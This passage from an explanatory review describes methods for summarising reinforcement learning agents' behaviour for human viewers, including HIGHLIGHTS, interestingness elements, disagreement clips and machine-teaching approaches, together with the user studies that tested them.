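# Summaries of reinforcement learning agents' behaviour, and how much human feedback they need

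## What is a summary of an agent's behaviour, and where do people come in?

A behaviour summary is a small set of clips or examples that gives a person a general idea of how an agent acts. Researchers also call it a policy summary or strategy summary. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as the software that plays a video game, steers a rescue drone or drives a car. Most summaries are short videos, but some are text, like those that Admoni, Hallak and colleagues generated with a language model in *From Actions to Words* (2026).

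Someone deciding whether to let a driving agent act alone may learn little from watching it drive. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that an hour of watching may show nothing but a car stuck in traffic, and that people who review long recordings give up early or stop paying attention. Nobody can review every situation on paper either, because each one combines speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several sensors, and there are far too many combinations. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, add that even an experienced driver has probably never considered many of these situations, such as a child running out after a ball or a tyre exploding on the car in front.

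So the person needs a selection of clips, and its usefulness depends a good deal on who or what chooses them. The viewer would learn very little from several clips of uninterrupted motorway driving, and more from clips of the same length that show the car braking for a pedestrian or overtaking another vehicle.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward in total. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives it four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. A state is the agent's situation at one moment,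 as described to the agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A small grid world from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) serves as an example. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or pick something up. A blue ball is worth 4 points, a green ball 2 and a red ball −2. The agent loses 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. A run ends when the agent reaches a goal tile or has taken 70 steps.

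The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in each state. (Some policies give probabilities over actions instead.) A run of consecutive states, with the actions taken in them, is a trajectory, and a clip is a short trajectory shown to a person. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

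Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Now suppose the agent is directly in front of a lava tile, with the goal just behind the lava and no balls on the board. Without discounting, the Q-value of moving forward is −3 − 0.2 = −3.2, because going straight through takes two steps and enters the lava once. The Q-value of turning is −0.7, because turning and walking round takes seven steps. An agent that has learned these values turns, because turning has the higher Q-value.

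Suppose a second agent learned in the same world with a lava penalty of only 0.3. The straight route now comes to −0.5, which beats −0.7, so this agent walks into the lava. Solomon and colleagues produced their agents in roughly this way, training six policies with different weights on the hazards and the balls. Two agents that differ only in how they weigh lava will behave alike on every board where no lava lies in the way, so a viewer who sees only such boards cannot tell them apart, however many clips there are.

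### One decision or a whole policy

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning by what they try to explain: a single action, a particular sequence of events, or the policy. Behaviour summaries explain the policy. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), the longer journal version of their 2018 proposal, illustrates how local and global explanations differ with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to one patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would choose for each.

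Local explanations usually come after the event, but the person with the driving agent has to decide beforehand. Knowing why the car changed lanes yesterday gives them only limited help in predicting what it will do when a tyre bursts.

Researchers can also convey a whole policy without summarising it. Some train agents whose policy is readable from the start, for instance as a decision tree, and others fit a readable imitation to an unreadable policy. Both methods give people a rule to read, whereas a summary shows only examples of what the agent does. A summary therefore works even when the policy is a large neural network, but viewers have to generalise from the examples themselves. They might do this by inferring the agent's goals, or by expecting it to repeat what it did in similar situations. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) treats both as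 plausible, and a set of clips that suits one kind of viewer may mislead the other.

### The formal problem

Amir and Amir stated the problem formally in 2018. Given recorded runs of an agent, choose a set of k trajectories

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

The number of clips, k, is the summary budget, which limits the time and mental effort the viewer needs. Each clip covers more than one state because a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of a self-driving car's journey without seeing what came before and after. In their experiments with agents playing a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir used 5 clips (k = 5) of 40 states each (l = 40), so each summary contained 200 states.

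Even with a budget that small, recordings cut into 1,000 separate clips allow about 8 trillion different five-clip summaries. The formal statement fixes the size of a summary but not how to judge its quality, and methods differ mostly in the criterion they use for that. Amir and Amir's own algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, favours states with a large gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions.

In the 2019 version by Amir and colleagues, the summary consists of state-action pairs chosen from a simulator of the agent instead of trajectories chosen from recordings. The budget can also vary, so that the task is to find the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering a given part of the state space. With a fixed budget, viewers know in advance how much they will have to watch but not how much the summary omits, while with a guarantee the reverse is true.

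Access to a simulator also affects what a summary can show. If no tyre burst during the recorded runs, no selection from those runs can show how the car handles a burst tyre. Someone with a simulator can try to stage a burst, but only if they think to test for it.

### The 2018 framework

*Agent Strategy Summarization* is a proposal supported only by preliminary experiments, and it appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Its lasting contribution is dividing the problem into three components. People have a role in all three, and Amir and colleagues described the whole process from the outset as a collaboration between agents and people.

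State extraction takes the agent's policy and picks out the states worth showing. One method uses the agent's own calculations to find states where a wrong action would be catastrophic or where the agent has little confidence in its choice. The other uses human judgment, gathered through peer-designed agents. Researchers give people a skeleton agent that has everything except a decision rule and ask them to program the strategy they would use themselves. The branches in their code show which situations they thought worth distinguishing. For example, if most people programming a driving agent wrote a separate rule for wet roads, then wet roads probably belong in the summary.

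State representation concerns how to describe a state so that a person can make sense of it. A search-and-rescue robot may work from raw sensor readings as well as a map of the building. In the 2019 version, rescue experts help reduce this to the map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The reduction makes it easier to search for clips, but an algorithm cannot look for variety in a factor that the description leaves out. Collecting such descriptions from experts is slow manual work, so the 2019 version calls for systems that choose their questions to experts carefully.

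The interface presents the summary and lets the user influence what it shows. Video suits robots and cars, but an agent that gives investment advice may need text or charts. The operator of several rescue robots might ask for clips that best distinguish the robots, ask to see the riskiest situations, or describe a scene and ask what a robot would do in it. The 2019 version adds the idea of showing the user a simple summary, testing what they expect the agent to do in other states, and then adapting the summary to how they generalise.

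Amir and colleagues object that earlier tools for querying an agent require "much sophistication, knowledge and effort from users", and they offer automatic summaries as the remedy. Yet they also propose an interface for queries. They see the automatic summary as a starting point that users add to where it falls short. That seems sensible, but it leaves open how much of this extra input is worth a person's time.

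### What people can do

The least demanding role for people is to watch the clips. They use what they see to choose between agents, decide how much autonomy to grant, or prepare to take over in situations that the agent handles badly. In the Pac-Man experiments, participants compared summaries of two agents and picked the agent they wanted to play for them. Their choice did not affect the summaries or the agents.

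A user can also ask for clips. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), the user fills in drop-down menus to specify how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For a simulated highway, someone might request clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and finishes in lane 4, watch a few, and then narrow the request to cases where the car stays behind another vehicle throughout. The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries, but they help only people who have some idea of what to look for.

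When users only answer questions, the system has to choose which examples to show them. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, imagine a first responder who must decide which tasks to give an autonomous drone that can put out fires and deliver first-aid kits. Their system shows the user a situation and asks what they think the robot will do. From the answers, it estimates which candidate policies the user might believe the robot follows, then picks the next examples to correct the user's mistakes. Qian and colleagues also considered asking users to describe their beliefs, but found that people often did not understand the robot well enough to do so.

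People can also supply judgments of what matters, either indirectly, through peer-designed agents, or directly, by rating the "criticality" of a state. Criticality is how much the choice of action in a state affects the expected return. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this to a driving lesson in which the teacher tells the learner how critical the present moment is. The agent uses the ratings to learn faster, but they could also be used to rank moments for a summary.

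Such ratings are a person's estimate and can be wrong. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a car on a straight, empty road is in a critical state by the definition, because a sudden turn of the wheel would put it into a wall. The state doesn't seem critical to a human rater, who ignores an action that no sensible driver would take. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, which brings the definition closer to human intuition. This has a drawback for someone checking an unfamiliar agent, since an implausible action may be what they need to find out about.

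Finally, a person can give feedback that changes the agent. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) describes ITERS, a method that interrupts training at intervals to show the user the trajectories that score highest under the current reward. If that reward is badly written, the unwanted behaviour it encourages should appear in these trajectories. The user marks the unwanted stretches and explains what is wrong with them, and the system uses this feedback to adjust the reward for the next round of training. In preference learning, the user compares two clips instead. *Themis* (2026), a software library for preference learning, exports pairs of clips and stores people's choices to train a model of the reward.

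The study by Solomon and colleagues is a slightly different case because nothing was retrained. Participants corrected individual actions over five rounds, and after each round the system switched to whichever ready-made policy agreed best with the corrections so far. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose whether to adopt the change.

### Which of these count as human feedback

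Researchers use the word "feedback" in different ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for communication from a person to an agent that a system can use to learn a reward, and treats communication in the other direction as explanation. On this view, comparing two clips or correcting an action is feedback, but requesting clips is not, because the agent learns nothing from the request. Answers to a quiz are a borderline case. The paper has a category for "meta-level" feedback, such as answers to skill-assessment questions, which cannot become a reward directly but help a system interpret a person's other input.

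That definition suits research on training, but it is too narrow for summaries because under it, a user who spends half an hour composing queries contributes nothing. A more useful definition includes any user input that changes what the system shows or how the agent trains. Queries, quiz answers, judgments of importance, preferences and corrections all count as human feedback. Watching does not count, nor does deciding to hand the agent a task, although both take effort.

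Metz and colleagues also separate proactive feedback, which people volunteer, from reactive feedback, which a system requests. The distinction matters when comparing how much effort methods require, because someone writing ten queries has to work out what is worth asking, even if answering ten quiz questions takes just as long.

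## How does an agent choose highlight clips without human help, and how well do they work?

HIGHLIGHTS needs an agent's policy, its Q-values and a simulator to make a summary. People are involved only at the end, when they watch the clips. This makes it a useful baseline for methods that require more from their users, and researchers still use it as one. Admoni and colleagues tested their written summaries against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant designed to choose varied clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares the same variant with ASQ-IT, the query tool from the previous section.

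### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Amir and Amir explain this score with driving decisions. Choosing between two city turns matters little if both lead to similar arrival times, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can mean a long delay, so the gap is large. The measure is older than behaviour summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and other researchers had used it to decide when a trained agent should advise one that was still learning.

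HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a running list of the most important moments. With the settings from the Pac-Man experiments, it works like this:

1. The agent acts, and the program adds the state and action to a buffer that holds the latest 40 states.
2. The program computes the importance of the new state.
3. If the list has fewer than five entries, the state goes on it. If the list is full, the state has to beat the least important entry, which then drops out.
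4. The agent plays on for ten more states, and the program saves the contents of the buffer as the clip.
5. The program considers no new entries until 50 states have passed, so that clips do not overlap.

Each clip shows the important state, the 29 states before it and the ten after it. The program repeats this over 50 simulated games and outputs the five clips left on the list. Choosing clips during play takes less time and memory than recording everything and searching it afterwards.

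Because the program leaves a minimum gap between clips, the summary can miss the most important moments. Suppose a state with importance 100 goes on the list, and 20 states later the agent reaches one with importance 300. The program is still waiting, so it ignores the second state, which also comes too late to appear in the first clip. The agent will probably reach a similar state again over 50 games, so the summary may still include one like it.

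### Avoiding five versions of the same clip

The most important moments in a game are often alike. If escaping from ghosts matters most in Pac-Man, a summary may consist of five clips of escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV addresses this by changing the comparison in step 3. It finds the state on the list that is most similar to the new one and replaces that state if the new one is more important. It needs a measure of how different two states are, such as the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe them.

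In this invented example, a summary has room for two clips (k = 2), and four states arrive in order from A to D. In A, Pac-Man is in an empty corridor. In B, ghosts are closing in from both sides, and in C the same thing happens in another part of the maze. In D, Pac-Man is in a corridor much like the one in A, but with a few pellets at the end.

| New state | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS list | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV list |
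|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | A | A |
| B | 250 | A, B | A, B |
| C (resembles B) | 230 | B, C | A, B |
| D (resembles A) | 20 | B, C | B, D |

HIGHLIGHTS replaces A with C, because C's importance is 230 and A's is only 2, and then rejects D, because its importance of 20 is lower than C's. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with B and rejects C, then compares D with A and replaces A with D. Its summary shows the viewer one narrow escape and one quieter moment, but leaves out C, the second most important state.

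HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's choice depends on the order in which states arrive. If B and C had come first, they would have filled both places, and neither A nor D could have replaced them, so the summary would have shown two escapes. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* by recording the agent first, then sorting the states by importance and going down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already chosen. In the example, this selects B and D whatever the order.

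### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time. In the game, Pac-Man earns points by eating pellets while ghosts chase it through the maze, and it can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a power pellet. The weakest agent trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the middle one trained for 400 games and averaged 2,732, and the best trained for 2,000 games and averaged 3,826.

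Forty people took part in the first experiment, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person compared nine pairs of summaries and picked an agent each time, earning ten cents for a correct choice. The videos hid the score. Both summaries in a pair came from the same method, either HIGHLIGHTS or one of two baselines. One baseline took clips at random from the agent's games. The other used the first five clips of play, to imitate someone who watches the agent until they run out of time.

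People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either baseline. Their odds of choosing correctly were 12.09 times as high as with the first clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people were right half the time with a baseline, multiplying their odds by 2.38 would make them right about 70% of the time, and multiplying them by 12.09 would make them right about 92% of the time.

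The first clips were most misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the best, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent happened to take more risks early on. One participant thought its "risky turns" would end its game before the other agent's. Without a summary, most people would watch from the start until they got bored, and this result suggests that doing so could mislead them, though it comes from one game and three agents.

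Random clips were much harder to beat, and HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than them only when people compared the middle agent with the best. The weakest and best agents differ so much that random clips were enough to tell them apart, while the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart with any summary.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time both versions beat random clips across all the pairs, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Variety made a significant difference only in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where the odds ratio of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS was 4.2. Participants often explained this choice by pointing to a clip of the weakest agent getting eaten or the middle agent eating ghosts. HIGHLIGHTS had done better on this pair in the first experiment,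 so the second may have exaggerated the difference, but it remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS results from both.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people choosing between the middle and best agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS again led to better choices than random clips without raising confidence. In the easiest comparison, people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out. If so, viewers can't easily judge whether they need more clips.

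Participants also compared the helpfulness of two summaries of the same agent, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral and 7 favoured HIGHLIGHTS. The median was 6 against the first clips and 5 against random ones, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. That agent could lure ghosts towards it and then eat them, a skill that the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed but many of the other summaries did not. A weak agent has fewer skills to show, so the choice of clips matters less.

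These experiments tested only whether people could tell which of two agents would score more, not whether they could predict an agent's next move or find a particular fault.

### Problems with the importance score

Amir and Amir give another possible reason why people cared less about how the clips of the weaker agents were chosen. With less training, those agents had less accurate Q-values, so the importance scores were less accurate too. The method's most serious limitation is that the scores come entirely from the agent's own estimates, and a poor agent may have a small gap between its Q-values at a moment that any person would consider important.

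In the previous section's lava example, the gap in value between moving forward and turning is 2.5 for the agent that walks round the lava, but only 0.2 for the agent that walks into it. A chance to pick up a ball worth 4 points could easily push the lava moment out of the second agent's summary. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if the other agents had learned to avoid lava.

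The score also depends on the worst available action, which may be one the agent never takes. Huber and colleagues ran into this when they moved from a simple Pac-Man with four possible moves to the Atari version with nine. Several of the nine often have the same effect, and two of their three agents clearly avoided some of them. Training had therefore taught the agents little about the value of those actions, and the lowest Q-value could be almost anything. Huber and colleagues switched to the gap between the best and the second-best action. (The "critical states" in a later section on trust are a related idea.)

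Both versions of the score can mislead. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and a car can pass it on the left (Q-value 10), pass it on the right (10) or drive into it (−100). The original score is 110, but the revised score is 0 because the two best actions are equally good. On the empty road from the previous section, the car can carry on (10), change lanes (9) or steer into a wall (−100). The original score is again 110, so the two situations rank equally. The revised score is 1, so the empty road ranks above the obstacle.

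Some agents have no Q-values because they learn a policy directly. For these agents, *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) uses the difference in probability between the two most likely actions. This difference is easy to compute, but it measures how strongly the agent prefers its first choice, which can be very strong even when the choice hardly matters.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) combine the importance score with progress towards a goal. They multiply the best-minus-worst gap by the value of the state relative to the value of the goal state, then average the result over a whole run. They tested this on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In a moon-landing game, the five runs with the largest average gap all lasted until the 1,000-step limit and earned an average reward of 117. The five that the new score ranked highest took 319 steps on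 average and earned 207. In a second task, swinging up a jointed arm, the difference was tiny (68.8 steps against 70.0).

Clifford F and colleagues checked each score's top run by going back to every state in it, forcing the agent to do something else and letting it carry on from there. In the arm-swinging task, every detour from the new score's top run took longer, whereas some detours from the original score's top run were quicker. This shows that the new score is better at finding an agent's best runs, but not that it makes better summaries. A summary made up of an agent's best runs would make the agent look better than it is, and HIGHLIGHTS ranks single moments, not averages over whole runs. They did not run a user study. The method is also less useful for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its runs are equally good.

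A moment's importance score doesn't measure how often it occurs. Pac-Man participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and Amir and Amir accept that viewers should learn how likely such events are so that they don't overweight or underweight them.

### Interestingness elements

Frequency is one of four criteria that Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use to choose clips. They keep the HIGHLIGHTS format of short clips around a key moment, but want to show people what an agent is bad at as well as what it is good at. Their criteria, which they call interestingness elements, are:

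- **Frequency**: the states that the agent visits most often or least often.
- **Certainty**: the states where the agent nearly always does the same thing, or where its choices vary most.
- **Value**: states that the agent values at least as highly as any state that can come next (maxima), or no more highly than any of them (minima).
- **Sequences**: the likeliest path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the agent getting out of a difficult situation.

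They measure certainty by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the N actions:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the proportion of the time the agent takes each action. With four actions, an agent that always takes the same action in a state scores 0, one that uses two actions equally scores 0.5, and one that uses all four equally scores 1.

The elements were tested with Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river, jumping on logs, to reach lily pads. The "optimized" agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from further away. This made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2. The "fear-water" agent had a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad. It never entered the river and so never got past level 1.

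Sequeira and Gervasio made 11 kinds of summary, some with one element and some with several. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw six kinds of summary, each showing videos of all three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

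Which clips worked best depended on the agent. The table gives the distance between where people said each agent spent its time and where it actually spent it, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch).

| Clips shown | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Uncertain moments | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Frequent moments | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
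| Frequent and infrequent moments | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Minima showed people almost perfectly where the fear-water agent spent its time, but they were the worst of the 11 kinds of summary at showing where the optimized agent did. How well a kind of clip worked also depended on the question. Frequent moments gave people a nearly perfect sense of which agents could reach higher levels (a distance of 0.00, on a similar scale) but a very poor sense of which ones needed help (0.73). Infrequent moments had the opposite result, with distances of 0.92 for reaching higher levels and 0.03 for needing help.

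Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good moments or only bad ones misleads people. Clips of minima or of uncertain moments made the optimized agent look worse than it was. The researchers recommend mixing opposites, especially frequent and infrequent moments, which worked well for judging where the optimized and high-vision agents needed practice. Summaries with one clip of each of six kinds were more varied, but they left people with a poor picture overall and the lowest confidence in their answers. A single sequence gave people a fairly accurate ranking of the agents and the highest confidence, though confidence did not differ significantly across the 11 kinds of summary.

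No summary did well at showing where the fear-water agent needed practice, partly because of how the answers were scored. Sequeira and Gervasio based the correct answer on the agent's deaths in each part of the game. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never went in, so participants who reasonably said it needed practice there scored worse.

The larger practical difficulty is that, if the best kind of clip depends on the agent, someone who doesn't know the agent yet can't know which kind to ask for. *IxDRL* doesn't solve this problem. It extends the elements to agents that use deep neural networks, but uses them mainly to group similar runs and identify which parts of a task affect the agent most. Sequeira and Gervasio demonstrated it on three simulated tasks but didn't test it with people.

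### Clips of two agents disagreeing

Separate summaries of two agents may not help people choose between them. The summaries may show both agents handling the same crucial moments in the same way, particularly if both are good. If they show different moments, the viewer doesn't see what the other agent would have done. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore select moments when the two agents would act differently.

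The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm puts one of two agents, the Leader, in control and checks which action the other, the Disagreer, would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records what happens. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the Leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

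This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program has to rank them. Amitai and Amir first put both agents' Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1, since two agents may use very different numbers for the same outcome. The value of a state, V(s), is then the sum of the highest Q-values that the two agents give it. The importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the states where the agents end up:

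importance = |V(last state of the Leader) − V(last state of the Disagreer)|

Suppose after five steps the Leader's frog is next to a lily pad, in a state the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the Disagreer's frog is stuck at the roadside, in a state they value at 0.4 and 0.5. The importance is the difference between the sums, (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.8. If the agents' cars overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is 0, however strongly the agents disagreed about which side to take. A score based only on the moment of disagreement would not show that both choices led to the same place.

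In the first of two user studies, 74 people compared three reasonably good Frogger agents, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, with clips chosen by the best-minus-second-best score. The other group saw disagreement clips, which showed both agents on screen at once. The disagreement group was significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three pairs.

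The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble even with the agent that scored twice as much as the others. Several people thought it was indecisive, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. When a summary has so few clips, one odd clip can determine how people judge the agent.

The second study used a simulated highway, where no agent was simply better than the others. One agent preferred to drive fast with a clear lane ahead, one to keep its distance from other cars, and one to drive fast in the right-hand lane. The 45 participants saw both types of summary and said which agent showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips had a much smaller advantage than in the first study. They led to significantly better answers for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping agent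 happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, they led to worse answers, but not significantly. Participants had no clear preference for either method, and neither study found a significant difference in confidence.

Disagreement clips seem to be a better way to find the stronger of two competent agents, but the evidence that they convey differences in style is weak. The studies also changed both which moments people saw and whether they saw the two agents in the same situation, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The method needs the Q-values of both agents and a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used on recordings of real cars.

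### Adding explanations of single decisions

All these summaries show what an agent does but not why, so two groups of researchers tried adding an explanation of the agent's decision to each clip.

Huber and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random clips. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps in green over the video. The three Pac-Man agents were neural networks with different rewards. One had the normal rewards, one earned points only for power pellets, and one had an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost.

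The choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. Without the maps, people picked the better of two agents 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 54% with random clips, where chance was 50%. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, they were also significantly better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent. This extends the earlier Pac-Man results to neural network agents and to a task closer to understanding an agent's strategy.

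Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the main results, though there were hints of a benefit. People who saw random clips picked the better agent 65% of the time with the maps and 54% without them, and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the agents' strategies somewhat better with the maps. But most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. The maps were hard to follow in a moving picture and easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread all over the screen, which they took to mean it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what to look at.

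Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried a more direct kind of explanation. In reward decomposition, an agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and chooses its action by their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

On the simulated highway, the agent received separate rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. A bar chart next to each situation showed how much of each reward the agent expected, so a viewer could see, for example, that an agent was moving over mainly to earn the lane-changing reward.

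Participants had to work out which rewards each agent prioritised. After exclusions, there were 127 participants for the highway agents and 159 for the Pac-Man agents, again in four groups. Bar charts improved people's answers in both settings, even though the groups with charts saw still images instead of video. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random ones only in Pac-Man, perhaps because the highway agents had too few ways to behave differently. Overall, HIGHLIGHTS did no better than random situations when both came with bar charts.

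Combining HIGHLIGHTS with charts did seem to help when an agent's preferences were close together. One highway agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and charts, 44% with random situations and charts, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random clips alone. These figures are for a single agent and have wide margins of error.

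Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favoured the bar charts, because participants had to identify which rewards the agent valued and the charts showed this almost directly. The charts would probably be less help in judging whether the agent could get out of a difficult situation. Reward decomposition also has to be part of the agent's training, so it can't be used on an agent already trained in the usual way, and it works only if the reward splits into parts that mean something to the viewer. In the highway environment, people who saw the charts gave more correct answers but were no more confident or satisfied than those who did not, so people's feelings were once again a poor guide to their understanding.

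## How do assumptions about the viewer change which examples are shown?

HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods rank moments using values the agent computes, so they would choose the same clips for any audience. Other methods start from a user model, an assumption about how the viewer generalises from a few clips. They then look for the examples that would best help such a viewer predict the agent's behaviour.

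### Choosing examples as a teacher would

These methods come from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the right answer looks for a small set of examples that will lead a particular student to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who has to find, to within 0.001, the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label switches from "no" to "yes". The student needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if they can ask for the label of any point, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the switching point needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

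The teacher also has to know how the student learns. Suppose the lesson is the slope of a straight line through zero. One point on the line is enough for a student who fits the data exactly. But a student whose statistical method pulls estimates towards zero will draw the line too flat unless the teacher compensates with a point above it. A behaviour summary can't exaggerate like this, because it can only choose among clips of what the agent really does.

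For a summary, the task is to find the set T of k examples that solves

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) subject to |T| = k

Here π* is the agent's policy, M is the user model, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer who reasons like M would reconstruct from the examples. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for instance by the share of unseen states in which the viewer would correctly predict the agent's action. This defines a good summary precisely, but only for viewers who resemble M.

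### Viewers who work out the agent's goals

One candidate for M is inverse reinforcement learning. The viewer assumes the agent is collecting as much reward as it can, and asks which rewards would explain its behaviour. Each choice the agent makes rules out some possible rewards.

In this invented example, a robot earns w1 points for each tin it collects and w2 for each bottle. The viewer knows this but doesn't know the two weights. The robot makes three choices:

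| Robot takes | Robot passes up | Difference (tins, bottles) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tin | 1 bottle | (1, −1) | w2 ≤ w1 |
| 2 bottles | 1 tin | (−1, 2) | w1 ≤ 2·w2 |
| 2 tins | 1 bottle | (2, −1) | w2 ≤ 2·w1 |

The first two choices give w2 ≤ w1 ≤ 2·w2, so a tin is worth between one and two bottles. The teacher can drop the third demonstration because it adds no information. If a tin is worth at least as much as a bottle, and a bottle's value isn't negative, then two tins are worth at least one bottle.

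HIGHLIGHTS would instead favour the third choice. Suppose a tin is really worth 3 points and a bottle 2. The gap between the robot's two options is then 1 point in each of the first two choices and 4 in the third, so the third has the highest importance score. But the third choice was also the most predictable, and a viewer would learn how the robot weighs tins against bottles from the two closer decisions.

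In general, whenever the agent takes action a in state s instead of some other action b, the viewer learns that

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The vector w holds the reward weights, and μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature (tins, bottles and so on) the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. Multiplying the two gives the Q-value, so the inequality just means that the agent's choice has a Q-value at least as high as the alternative's.

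Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on these inequalities, called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT):

1. Work out every inequality that the agent's full policy implies. The weights that satisfy them all form the policy's behavioural equivalence class, meaning the set of reward functions for which this policy is the best one.
2. Remove the redundant inequalities, like the third one above.
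3. Generate demonstrations from each starting state and note which of the remaining inequalities each one reveals.
4. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

The viewer doesn't have to find the true weights, because any weights in the equivalence class lead to equally good behaviour, apart from useless solutions such as a reward of zero everywhere.

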